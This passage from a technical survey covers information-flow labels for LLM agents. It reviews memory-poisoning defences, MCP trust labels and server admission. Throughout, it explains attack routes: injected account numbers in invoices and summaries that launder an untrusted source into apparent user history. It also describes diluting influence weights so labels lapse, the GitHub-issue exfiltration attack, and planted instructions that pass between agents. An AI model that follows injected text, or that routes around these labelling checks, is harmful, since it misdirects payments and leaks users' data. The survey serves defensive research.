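
The defence also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. All three succeeded after the team added a logged approval step for individual values, which is a form of endorsement. The tests were small and used only one logo and one small language model, although the decision to block does not depend on the model.

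The list of decoders is a weak point. When the team left a decoder off the list, that decoder's output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. By the same rule, the plain text of Acme's email would count as trusted unless the company registered its email reader. The ledger also does not record anything that travels outside the layer, such as an instruction that one agent paraphrases to another through a separate channel.

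The protection is weaker when a record moves to another machine. A remote program that receives a record without the ledger can detect a forged label but not a genuine one attached to the wrong request, and the team tested that substitution only where the ledger was available. The server also creates a new signing key each time it starts and keeps the ledger in memory, so if the agent saved a record with Acme's account number, the record would fail its check after the next restart even if nobody had changed it.

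## Labels on agents' stored results and memory

An agent that works for the same people every day needs labels that outlast a restart. Many agents keep a *memory*, a store of notes and earlier results that they search when a new task begins. Text saved in one session can return weeks later without its label, just as the account number lost its label when it came back from the vendor table.

### How notes lose their sources

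Memory adds a risk that the vendor table didn't have. Many agents save a language model's short notes on the session instead of the original text, and a note can leave out where its facts came from.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent's note describes this as the user's own workflow. Similarly, an email that says "use this account for all future invoices" could become the note "we pay Acme at TEST-0000-4417", which reads like company practice.

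The team had six small open models write such notes, with a prompt that didn't ask for sources. On cases drawn from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. A filter for injected instructions didn't change the attacks' success rate, because the rewriting had removed the suspicious wording.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which one agent reviews a code change, reads a comment containing an injection and archives a summary. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted context and releases malicious code.

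According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), memory retrieval ranks notes by their similarity to the current task and never checks trust. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that, in one test, making the ranking also favour notes from trusted channels was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. A false note that closely matches the task can still be retrieved even if its source lowers its rank, so trust labels have to be enforced as a rule rather than used as one factor in the ranking.

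*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, distinguishes *persistence*, in which a false entry stays in the agent's store, from *propagation*, in which the agent reads the entry and writes new ones that repeat it. After propagation, deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place.

### SPA: storing the value, label and description apart

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) starts with an invoice much like the one in the vendor table. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay Monday's invoice. The instruction may change the planner's plan if the planner reads the stored invoice, but even if it doesn't read it, the plan may be correct and still send the money to the attacker's account.

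In SPA, the planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and no tool result ever returns to it. It therefore needs some other way to find Monday's invoice. SPA splits every stored result into three parts:

| Part | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| description | "Acme's invoice: account (text), amount (number)", from Monday's request | the planner |
| value | `{"account": "TEST-0000-4417", "amount": 480}` | the program that runs the plan |
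| label | (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}) | the checker |

The planner wrote its part of the description on Monday, before the agent fetched the invoice, so the invoice's text could not influence it. On Tuesday, the planner reads the description and writes a plan like this (shortened):

```
[{"type": "retrieve", "artifact_id": "acme-invoice", "output": "inv"},
 {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "send_money",
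  "inputs": {
    "recipient": {"attr": {"var": "inv", "path": ["account"]}},
    "amount":    {"attr": {"var": "inv", "path": ["amount"]}}}}]
```

SPA checks the plan's labels before running any of it. Let ℓ be the invoice's stored label, and let *pc* be the label of the request and of any conditions that led to the current step. The retrieved value gets the label

ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ pc

Because of the join, ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ and the round-trip condition holds. For a tool with ceiling π and inputs labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, SPA then requires

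pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ π

(Girrens and Wang put "trusted" at the top of their integrity order, so their formulas look different.) SPA rejects Tuesday's plan because the invoice is untrusted and `send_money` requires trusted inputs.

When a quarantined model rewrites text, SPA labels the output with the join of the labels on everything the model received. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore labeled untrusted, whatever its wording, and the laundering that Xu and colleagues found can't happen inside SPA.

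SPA also avoids two flaws in CaMeL. A plan can't use a variable from inside a branch after the branch ends, which rules out the program that leaked a secret through an untaken branch. A rejected plan ends the request, so there is no retry loop to exploit.

### What SPA's checks cost

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't test memory. Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, a version with several requests per task. For each of the 97 tasks, they mapped by hand which steps depend on earlier ones, split the task into two to five requests, and used GPT-5.4 to word the requests. The injected text is present from the start, and the agent keeps its stored results until the task ends.

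The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.4 nano. Each attack figure covers 949 runs.

| | AgentDojo, no label checks | AgentDojo, label checks | AgentDojo-MQ, no label checks | AgentDojo-MQ, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasks completed, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| tasks completed under attack | 54.7% | 29.5% | 60.0% | 33.7% |
| attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

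Almost all the protection in these tests came from planning first. On AgentDojo, only four attacks succeeded without label checks: three money transfers and one password change. The checks stopped all four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. In two of the runs counted in the final 0.2%, SPA rejected the plan, but AgentDojo still scored the attack as successful.

However, the tests may undervalue the checks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack targets tool outputs and barely tests delayed memory poisoning. Stored labels matter most against delayed poisoning, where an attacker can plant a plausible account number for the agent to use later without needing to change the agent's plan.

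Hiding stored values from the planner did little harm. When a later request needed an earlier result and SPA had stored one, the plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without. These rates fall to 73.4% and 80.1% if cases where the earlier request failed to store anything count as misses. In a separate test without label checks, letting the planner read the stored values raised the share of completed tasks only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

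The larger loss came from rejected plans. With checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of plans on AgentDojo and 45% on AgentDojo-MQ, mostly because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs. One cause is that SPA applies a single ceiling to all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted note to the recipient blocks a payment just as an untrusted account number does. SPA also gives each stored result one label, like a database that labels whole rows, and cannot endorse a value after someone has checked it. Girrens and Wang propose labeling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument and allowing limited endorsement.

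### NeuroTaint: inferring influence from meaning

SPA assumes that everything a model reads may affect everything it writes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that instead tries to identify which sources actually affected an action. NeuroTaint audits the log after a run, using a *provenance graph* in which each node is a tool call and the links record how labelled data passed between calls.

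In one NeuroTaint example, an agent saves a confidential forecast of $84.6 million in revenue for a project in Mem0, a memory store for agents. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure. Neither session looks suspicious alone. NeuroTaint saves the forecast's label beside the stored text and writes its whole graph to disk. It reloads the graph when the second session starts and can then connect the report to the original document.

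Restoring that connection doesn't settle whether the forecast influenced the report. NeuroTaint therefore compares the text of the sensitive tool call with each source that could have reached it. It looks for:

- a unique marker that it added to the source;
- overlapping wording;
- similar meaning, measured with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about;
- similar meaning in one part of a long source.

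If none of these finds a match, the source may still have changed the agent's decision without leaving any text behind. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward all later messages to a new address, and nothing in a forwarded message would resemble that email. To detect this, NeuroTaint shows a language model the same history with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

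Cai and colleagues tested this on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influences the sensitive action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms, a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The table shows how many scenarios each system classified correctly.

| Scenarios | Total | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
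|---|---|---|---|
| data passes between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| a model rewrites the data several times | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| the source changes a decision but leaves no text | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| source and output share a topic, but no data flows | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| all scenarios | 400 | 371 | 202 |

The first row shows the value of saving labels, since FIDES has none left when the second session begins. The fourth row shows a serious weakness in NeuroTaint, which wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the output merely resembled the source. A company's notes on its suppliers all resemble one another, so a real agent's memory could produce far more false alarms than this benchmark did.

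Ten of the 13 misses had the opposite cause. Paraphrasing or storage had weakened the resemblance until it fell below a threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these flows but also raise more false alarms.

A second model can help filter out false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint reported, it dismissed all 16 false ones but also eight real ones.

The audit takes about a quarter of a second per step. It runs after the agent has acted, so it would report the payment to Acme's impostor without stopping it. NeuroTaint's saved labels are also unsigned, and *MemLineage* points out that anyone who can write to the memory store could change them.

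### MemLineage: signed entries with weighted parents

MemLineage signs each memory entry together with its trust level and a list of its parents, the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. It also gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a separate check reads the trust levels of the memories from which the action's arguments were derived. Untrusted memories remain available for answering questions.

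Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so a higher number is stricter. If w(p, c) is the weight of the link from parent p to entry c, and τ is a threshold, then

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

The maximum is a join that leaves out parents with weak links. *MemLineage* includes a proof that if every link in a chain weighs more than τ, an untrusted entry makes every later entry untrusted, however long the chain.

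MemLineage can set the weights in several ways. The simplest, called *Coarse*, gives weight 1 to everything the model had retrieved. With any threshold below 1, this is the ordinary join. Another method uses a second language model to score each parent's influence. Because that model reads the attacker's text, MemLineage passes the text as quoted data and limits its length.

Scores are likely to fall as a model rewrites its own notes. Suppose an email becomes a note, the note becomes part of a weekly summary, and so on. Link K in this chain has weight 0.9 · 0.7^(K−1). The table shows where the "untrusted" label disappears.

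| Link | Weight | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | kept | kept | lost |
| 4 | 0.31 | kept | kept | – |
| 5 | 0.22 | kept | lost | – |

A threshold of 0.3 works for four rewrites and fails at the fifth. Raising it makes the check less strict, because fewer parents then count. With these weights, any threshold above zero eventually fails, and 0.1 fails at the eighth link. The weights come from a scripted test, so nobody has yet shown how quickly a real model's scores would fall.

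If no parent has a strong enough link, MemLineage by default marks the new entry as *trusted*. After the fifth link, the attacker's account number therefore has a valid signature and a label that permits payment. This is worse than a missing label, because the safe default is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

*MemLineage* describes two other ways to exploit the default. An agent may save a note without recording its parent, or an attacker may dilute the influence of an untrusted source by surrounding it with trusted ones. In a test with a threshold of 0.3, an untrusted parent with weight 0.5 was detected, but one with weight 0.2 was not.

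Stricter settings close these gaps. An operator can refuse sensitive actions that depend on an entry without parents, count every parent with a weight above zero, or lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocks a legitimate case in which the user saves an instruction to send an email and the agent later follows it. According to the paper's analysis, the other two settings would block none of the four legitimate workflows it considers.

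### Why signatures alone were not enough

*MemLineage* compares the full system with a version that only signs entries. The attacks are scripted, so each cell in the results table shows whether one mechanism works, not an average over many trials.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered author | Poisoned entry signed with the agent's key | Agent's own summary of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
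| none | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| signatures only | blocked | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Another test resembles the Acme case. In one session, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's key. In the next, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counts as trusted and has no parents, so the email goes out. MemLineage keeps the summary's link to the vendor's document, so it blocks the email.

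With a real model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Because there were so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.08, both negligible compared with a language model call.

The scripted comparison used Coarse weights, so its clean results are evidence for saving an ordinary join with a signature, but they don't show that estimated influence is safe.

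### Exact joins and estimated influence

The join in SPA and in MemLineage's Coarse mode can't miss a source that the system recorded, but it spreads untrusted labels quickly. Suppose 5% of an agent's notes are untrusted, and the agent reads ten notes at random before writing each new one. A new note is trusted only if all ten are, so about 40% of new notes will be untrusted (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the agent then writes more notes, each based on ten of the new ones, over 99% of them will be untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for labelling rules that survive rewriting without blocking so much of an agent's useful work.

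Estimating influence slows this spread by leaving sources out of the join. If the system leaves out a source that did matter, the label may come back looser than it should, violating the round-trip condition. These errors accumulate with each rewrite. If an estimator recognises the true source in 95% of rewrites and its errors are independent, a label survives five rewrites only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An attacker can also choose wording that the estimator handles badly, so average benchmark accuracy overstates the protection.

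The join is the better basis for deciding on a payment, because a false alarm leads to a phone call, while a miss can lose the whole amount. An estimate is more useful in an audit like NeuroTaint's, where it helps people decide which old payments to investigate.

An agent can also get narrower labels without guessing. Costa and colleagues mention regenerating a reply from only the messages that seem to matter, and the same method would work for notes. If the model never receives Acme's email while it writes a note, the join can correctly leave out the email's label. An agent could also summarise each source separately and store each summary with its own label.

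Another method works for precise values such as account numbers. Xu and colleagues keep each note's source in metadata that the model can't write to, and match a tool call's arguments against the accounts, addresses and files recorded there. If several notes match, the system uses the least trusted one. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through as long as the metadata was intact.

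MemLineage has a similar check for individual arguments. If a payment contains an attacker's account number and a trusted bill contains the right one, the system can substitute the trusted number. In 13 test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this blocked every attacker's value and still completed nine of the actions, whereas using a single label for the whole context completed none. The method needs a trusted source, so it would help with an established supplier but not with a new one.

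*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memories from the main model, which avoids the need to estimate their influence. The model receives only a reference to each memory until a person or a checking model approves the exact value. The paper includes a machine-checked proof that hidden memories can affect the agent only through what the approval screen displays. PerMIT also stopped every attack in tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an attack in one session and triggers it in a later one. The protection depends on correct approvals, and a value approved for one tool stays approved for that tool. If Bob approves Acme's account number for payments, the agent could later use the same number when paying Birch.

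### When another program rewrites the notes

SPA, NeuroTaint and MemLineage all protect stores that their own software reads and writes. But an agent might export its supplier notes to a text file, which an accountant's script reformats before the agent reads it the next morning.

SPA would treat this as ordinary tool output and give it the label an administrator chose for the file-reading tool. If that label is "trusted", the attacker's account number would be labeled trusted too. NeuroTaint would find none of the metadata it saved beside the original note, so it could not restore the earlier source.

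MemLineage would reject the reformatted text if it arrived as a signed entry, because the signature would no longer match. But the agent could read the file with a normal tool and save what it finds as a new note. If nobody records the file as an untrusted parent, the new note has no parents, and MemLineage trusts it by default.

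## Labels in calls between agents and tool servers

SPA and MemLineage can keep labels on an agent's notes because the same software saves and reads the notes. But much of an agent's data comes from services that other organisations run, such as an email provider or a code host. A label can reach these services and return only if the messages between them and the agent carry it.

Messages between agents and tool servers often follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A *server* offers tools, such as one that searches a mailbox, and a *client* inside the agent's application calls them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes the basic exchange, in which the client sends `tools/list` and receives each tool's name, description and argument format. The client then sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. MCP's maintainers say developers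 download its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month.

MCP has no standard label for how secret an argument is or how far to trust a result. This matters most when an agent uses several servers, because data from one can leave through another. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that permission to read from one server and permission to write to another can each be harmless alone but together let an agent spread passwords or keys, even if the model does exactly what the user asked.

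### One call with labels

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that the FIDES researchers built with GitHub. The prototype puts labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP provides for extra data. Programs that don't support the labels ignore them and work as before. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every MCP request since July 2026 has had a `_meta` field because the client must state its protocol version there.

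A labelled call goes through these steps:

1. The client asks for the list of tools. The server can attach a policy to each one, written in Rego, a language for access rules.
2. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and the client adds their labels to the request.
3. A policy engine reads the labels and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means that a person has to decide.
4. If the call goes ahead, the server runs the tool and returns the result with labels of its own.
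5. The client keeps those labels and uses them in later calls.

Suppose the vendor table has an MCP server. A request to save Acme's account number could look like this, with names in place of the user IDs that the prototype uses:

```
{
  "name": "save_vendor",
  "arguments": {
    "vendor":  "Acme Supplies",
    "account": "TEST-0000-4417"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$":
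        {"integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": "public"},
      "$.arguments.account":
        {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": ["Alice", "Bob"]}
    }
  }
}
```

The keys use JSONPath, a notation for pointing at part of a JSON message. `$` refers to the whole message, and `$.arguments.account` refers to the account number.

Labels spread both down and up the message to parts that have none. The supplier's name inherits the label of `$` above it, so it is trusted and public. The `arguments` object takes on the restrictions of the account number inside it, because anyone who reads the object also reads the number. An explicit label overrides an inherited one, so the account number can be untrusted inside a trusted message.

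Microsoft's example policy also treats the label on `$` as the label of the model's context, meaning everything that could have influenced the decision to make this call. Here the planner never saw Acme's email, so the context is trusted.

Inheritance is risky if the client omits a label. Without its own entry, the account number would inherit "trusted, public" from `$`, which is looser than its true label. Inheritance is safe only if the label on `$` is at least as strict as the true label of every part without its own entry.

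### A policy for posting messages

Microsoft's example policy covers a tool that posts to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. The policy engine goes through three rules in order:

- If the context is trusted, allow the call.
- If every member of the channel may read the message, allow the call.
- Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who would gain access.

To apply the second rule, the engine needs a list of the channel's current members, so Microsoft extended Rego to let policies call the server's read-only tools during the check.

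The first rule permits a release even to people outside the reader list. The reasoning, known as robust declassification, is that an attacker cannot have triggered a decision made in a trusted context. The rule guards against prompt injection but not against a mistake by the model.

Microsoft's second example involves such a mistake. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. If the agent reads both emails before replying, the label of anything it writes has these readers:

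{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply.

The same label also stops the agent from replying to Priya, even if the reply contains only her own figures, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. The agent could avoid this by handling each email in a separate context.

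### How GitHub's server chooses its labels

GitHub's MCP server can return labels with its results if the client requests them in a header. It has no record of where each piece of text came from, so it works out the label from the type of content and from who can access it. The documentation for *Package ifc*, the part of the server that defines the labels, gives the rules:

| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
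|---|---|---|
| file in a public repository | untrusted | public |
| file in a private repository | trusted | private |
| issues in a public repository | untrusted | public |
| issues in a private repository | untrusted | private |
| published releases of a public repository | trusted | public |
| releases of a public repository, including a draft | trusted | private |
| security alerts for any repository | untrusted | private |

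Anybody can propose a change to a public repository, so its files may contain an attacker's text, but only collaborators can change files in a private one. Microsoft's article describes issues from private repositories as trusted too, but the package marks all issues as untrusted.

The label "private" stands for the people who can read the repository. The client looks up these readers only when data is about to leave, which keeps messages short and the list current. But the label doesn't name the repository, so a client that saved a value with this label alone could not later work out who may read it.

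A search across several repositories returns one label for the whole list, and a single private match makes the result private. According to the package's documentation, a "public" label on one item would be unsafe once the items are mixed in the model's context. Labels on individual items become useful if the client can separate the items before the model reads them. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, already does this for untrusted results with the Dual LLM pattern. Microsoft's researchers want to do the same with individual fields.

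GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, experimentally supports these labels. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result and sends it as the label on `$`. It applies built-in policies to some of the GitHub server's tools and does not yet support other servers.

### Servers that send no labels

Few servers send labels, so Microsoft also published a *gateway*, a program that sits between the client and ordinary servers and adds the labels. To connect a server, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a Python function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A labelling function for the vendor table could mark account numbers as untrusted while leaving suppliers' names trusted. The developer has to write that function correctly and update it when the server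 changes.

The other route requires no code for individual tools. MCP already lets a server describe each tool with yes-or-no *annotations*. Microsoft proposes turning them into rules like these:

| The server describes the tool as | Policy |
|---|---|
| read-only, within a closed system | allow every call |
| read-only, with access to outside sources | allow only if all arguments are public |
| destructive | may always need the user's approval |

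A web search belongs in the second row, because the search terms go to an outside company and could reveal a secret.

The client can infer labels for results as well. It assumes that every argument may have influenced the result, marks results from tools with outside access as untrusted, and marks results as private if the tool requires a login.

If a server omits the annotations, the protocol treats the tool as destructive and as having outside access. This default is safe, but the user then has to approve every call. The annotations are also coarse. A tool that adds a supplier only adds data, so it is neither read-only nor destructive, and none of the three rules covers it.

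### SAMOS: labels on tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a master's project at Brown University. SAMOS labels tools instead of data. For each tool, a developer or administrator sets the confidentiality of what it reads and of the places it writes to, each as "high" or "low". Optional settings list the network addresses, files and programs the tool needs, and an administrator can use these lists to restrict the container it runs in.

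All calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each tool call. The gateway needs no changes to the model, and nobody has to label individual values.

Ntousakis applied the design to a known attack on GitHub's server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. One issue contains instructions to read all the author's repositories and add what they contain to the public README file. SAMOS and Microsoft's design stop this attack at different points:

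| Step | SAMOS | Microsoft's design |
|---|---|---|
| read the public issue | session becomes low | context becomes untrusted and public |
| read a private repository | blocked | allowed, and context becomes untrusted and private |
| write to the public README | not reached | blocked |

Because SAMOS stops earlier, it can block legitimate tasks. A developer might want an agent to read a public bug report and then fix the bug in private code. Nothing would leave the private repository, but SAMOS would block the task at the second step.

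A label on a tool can't distinguish between the data that the tool reads. GitHub's `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is right for every call. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a level with each result, which amounts to labelling the data. Alternatively, the developer could split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`, but then the planner has to choose the right one. The vendor table has the same problem, because one lookup tool returns both Birch's verified account number and Acme's unverified one. SAMOS's two levels also cover only confidentiality, so they could not mark Acme's number as untrusted.

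SAMOS assumes that the tools behave correctly, and its evaluation covers only this one attack. Its gateway starts a new session whenever a client connects. MCP removed sessions from the protocol in July 2026, and servers that need to link calls now issue an identifier that the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A gateway would need its own way to group calls. If it relied on an identifier that the model fills in, an injected instruction could make the model omit it and start again with a clean record. Copilot CLI avoids this problem because the client itself keeps the context label.

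### Whether to believe a server's labels

Any label or annotation from a server is only as reliable as the server. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. When the developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. According to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, the compromise was to make every annotation a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

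The post also makes a case for hints. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust their hints and can base policies on them. A policy engine can also combine hints with other evidence, so not every hint has to be right. In practice, however, most clients trust any server the user has installed. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists implicit trust among the protocol's risks.

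The post calls a field a contract if it is useful only when true, and recommends leaving such guarantees to the authorisation system, the transport or the software that runs the tools, rather than to annotations. Network controls or a sandbox can stop a tool from sending data out regardless of its annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* still lists "hints or contracts" as an open question.

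By this test, a label can be either one, depending on its value. A client can safely accept "untrusted" or "private" from any server, since a false one can only block too much. It needs to trust the server before it accepts "trusted" or "public". A client can handle both cases by setting a minimum label for each server and joining it to whatever the server returns:

ℓ_result = ℓ_server ⊔ ℓ_minimum

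For a stranger's server, the minimum could be (untrusted, everyone). A "trusted" label from that server would then have no effect, but a short list of readers would still apply. For the company's own server, the minimum could be (trusted, everyone), which leaves the server's labels unchanged.

Policies from servers need similar care, because a malicious server could supply one that allows every call. A server's policy can add to the client's restrictions but should not replace them. A dishonest server can also ignore the labels on a request, so before sending data, the client has to check that the server is allowed to receive it.

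### The proposal to standardise labels

A private `_meta` key works only between programs whose developers have agreed on it. For other clients to use labels, the labels have to become part of MCP, which changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations". A summary on the page of a related proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists SEP-1913's main features. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from an outside source or possibly malicious, and state where the data came from. Requests would carry similar marks, which would persist as the agent kept working, and a search could return separate marks for each item.

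These marks would have helped against the GitHub attack, because a client could refuse to send private data to a tool with outside access. They would not be enough in the case of Priya and Marco, because both emails are private and none of the listed marks identifies the people allowed to read each email.

SEP-1913 had not been accepted by early December 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, written for the group that discusses such proposals, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether tool results should have annotations at all. The project's official list of SEPs, as of 28 November, does not include SEP-1913 among accepted or final proposals.

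SEP-1913 is unlikely to be in the next release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the roadmap of 16 November, that release is due on 30 March 2027, and every included proposal must be final by mid-January 2027. As an older draft, SEP-1913 needs a sponsor and a place in the review queue before its next formal review. Trust labels are not among the roadmap's priorities, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer wait. The maintainers are also considering removing MCP's existing content annotations, which state the content's intended audience and priority, because few developers use them.

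Microsoft's researchers also plan to work with the MCP community on a proposal for their own labels and policies. Until the community agrees on one format, a client may have to translate between several.

### Checking a server before using it

The rule that clients may believe a trusted server leaves each client to decide which servers those are. Metere proposes a way to check. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address, stating its identity and the highest level of data it is cleared to handle, such as "confidential". Before using the server, the client's application checks that:

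- an approved and unexpired key signed the document;
- the owner of that key has the right to approve that level;
- the level is at least as high as the task requires;
- the document covers this server's address, if it lists any addresses.

The application also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tool before sending them. An injected instruction to delete a mailbox would fail if the company had permitted only searching and drafting.

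Metere had a small language model generate attacks on these checks. The software rejected all 27,025 distinct attempts to bypass the tool list and all 14,378 forged documents. The large counts add little evidence of security, because the software compares tool names exactly and nobody can forge a signature without the key. An earlier set of tests was more informative because it revealed that the software had failed to tie a document to a server's address.

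The system already runs in Metere's product, Enclawed. Metere built it to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server, but Google publishes no such document, so the application skips the document check for Gmail. It relies instead on a signed file from Enclawed's developers and the list of permitted tools. The proposal is also before the MCP community as SEP-2809, another draft.

Admission lets a client verify that a server is trusted, and the clearance level limits what the client should send it. Admission does not show that the label on any particular result is correct, and Metere notes that an admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a related proposal, proposes signing every message, but a server could still sign a false label.

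### After the server saves the value

If the `save_vendor` call succeeds with the account number correctly labelled as untrusted, the server writes the number to its own database. The label is in the message's `_meta`, and the prototype's format doesn't require the server to keep it. Unless the developers make the server store the label too, as RESIN and IFDB do, it has to assign a new one when an agent next requests Acme's details.

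Microsoft's rules for inferring labels would get this case wrong. The lookup tool reads a closed system and requires a login, so its results are labeled private, but nothing marks them as untrusted. If the request is trusted, Acme's number is labeled trusted too, and the payment program can pay the attacker.

The GitHub server's rules have the same gap. An agent reads a stranger's issue in a public repository and copies part of it into a notes file in a private one. When the agent later reads the notes, the server labels them "trusted" because only collaborators can change files there. But the agent acted as a confused deputy when it used a collaborator's account to add the stranger's text, which now has the same label as text a collaborator wrote.

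A client can prevent this if it knows how the server will label whatever it reads from a given place. Call that label λ. The client allows a write of a value with label ℓ only if

ℓ ⊑ λ

When the value returns, its label ℓ′ is λ, so the round-trip condition ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ holds. This is close to Flume's rule for files, but a policy in the client enforces it rather than the operating system. Under this policy, the agent could not copy the stranger's text into the notes file, but it could put it in a private issue, which the server always labels as untrusted. For Acme, the company would need a separate table of unverified suppliers, with a lookup tool whose results are always untrusted.

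The policy applies only to clients that use it. If an older script copies rows from the unverified table to the main one, the next lookup returns Acme's number as trusted. A gateway that recorded the label of every value it passed on would also miss the copy, because the script connects directly to the database.

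## Handing work from one label-tracking agent to another

The tool being called can itself be an agent with its own planner, which may follow instructions in the text it receives, whereas a database would only store the text.

Developers often divide work among agents to keep each agent's job small. A *parent* agent takes the user's request and calls *child* agents as if they were ordinary tools. In an example from Microsoft's developer guide *Agents as tools*, a travel agent reports a booked flight and its price, and the parent copies both into its request to an expense agent, so the travel agent's output becomes part of the expense agent's instructions.

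Suppose the company splits its invoice agent into a parent, a mail agent and a payments agent, and runs each in its own CaMeL interpreter. When a user asks for Acme's latest invoice to be paid, the parent's planner might write:

```
invoice = mail_agent("Find the latest invoice from Acme Supplies.")
payments_agent(f"Pay this invoice: {invoice}")
```

The parent's interpreter labels `invoice` as untrusted, and the parent's planner never reads it. But the payments agent treats its parent as its user, so its planner reads the whole message, including Acme's text, as a trusted request. The text changes from untrusted to trusted as it passes between the agents, which breaks the round-trip condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) had already described child agents as confused deputies that launder an attacker's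 requests.

### Three secure agents that leak together

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The parent agent could call an SQL agent, which queried a database, and a notification agent, which sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the parent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The team had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

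The SQL agent and the parent followed the same plans with or without the planted text, as CaMeL is designed to ensure. The parent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the planted request as part of its instructions and added a second step to its plan, to email the outside address.

All three agents had *control-flow integrity*, but the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a *control-flow plan* as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given what earlier tools return. An agent or system has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

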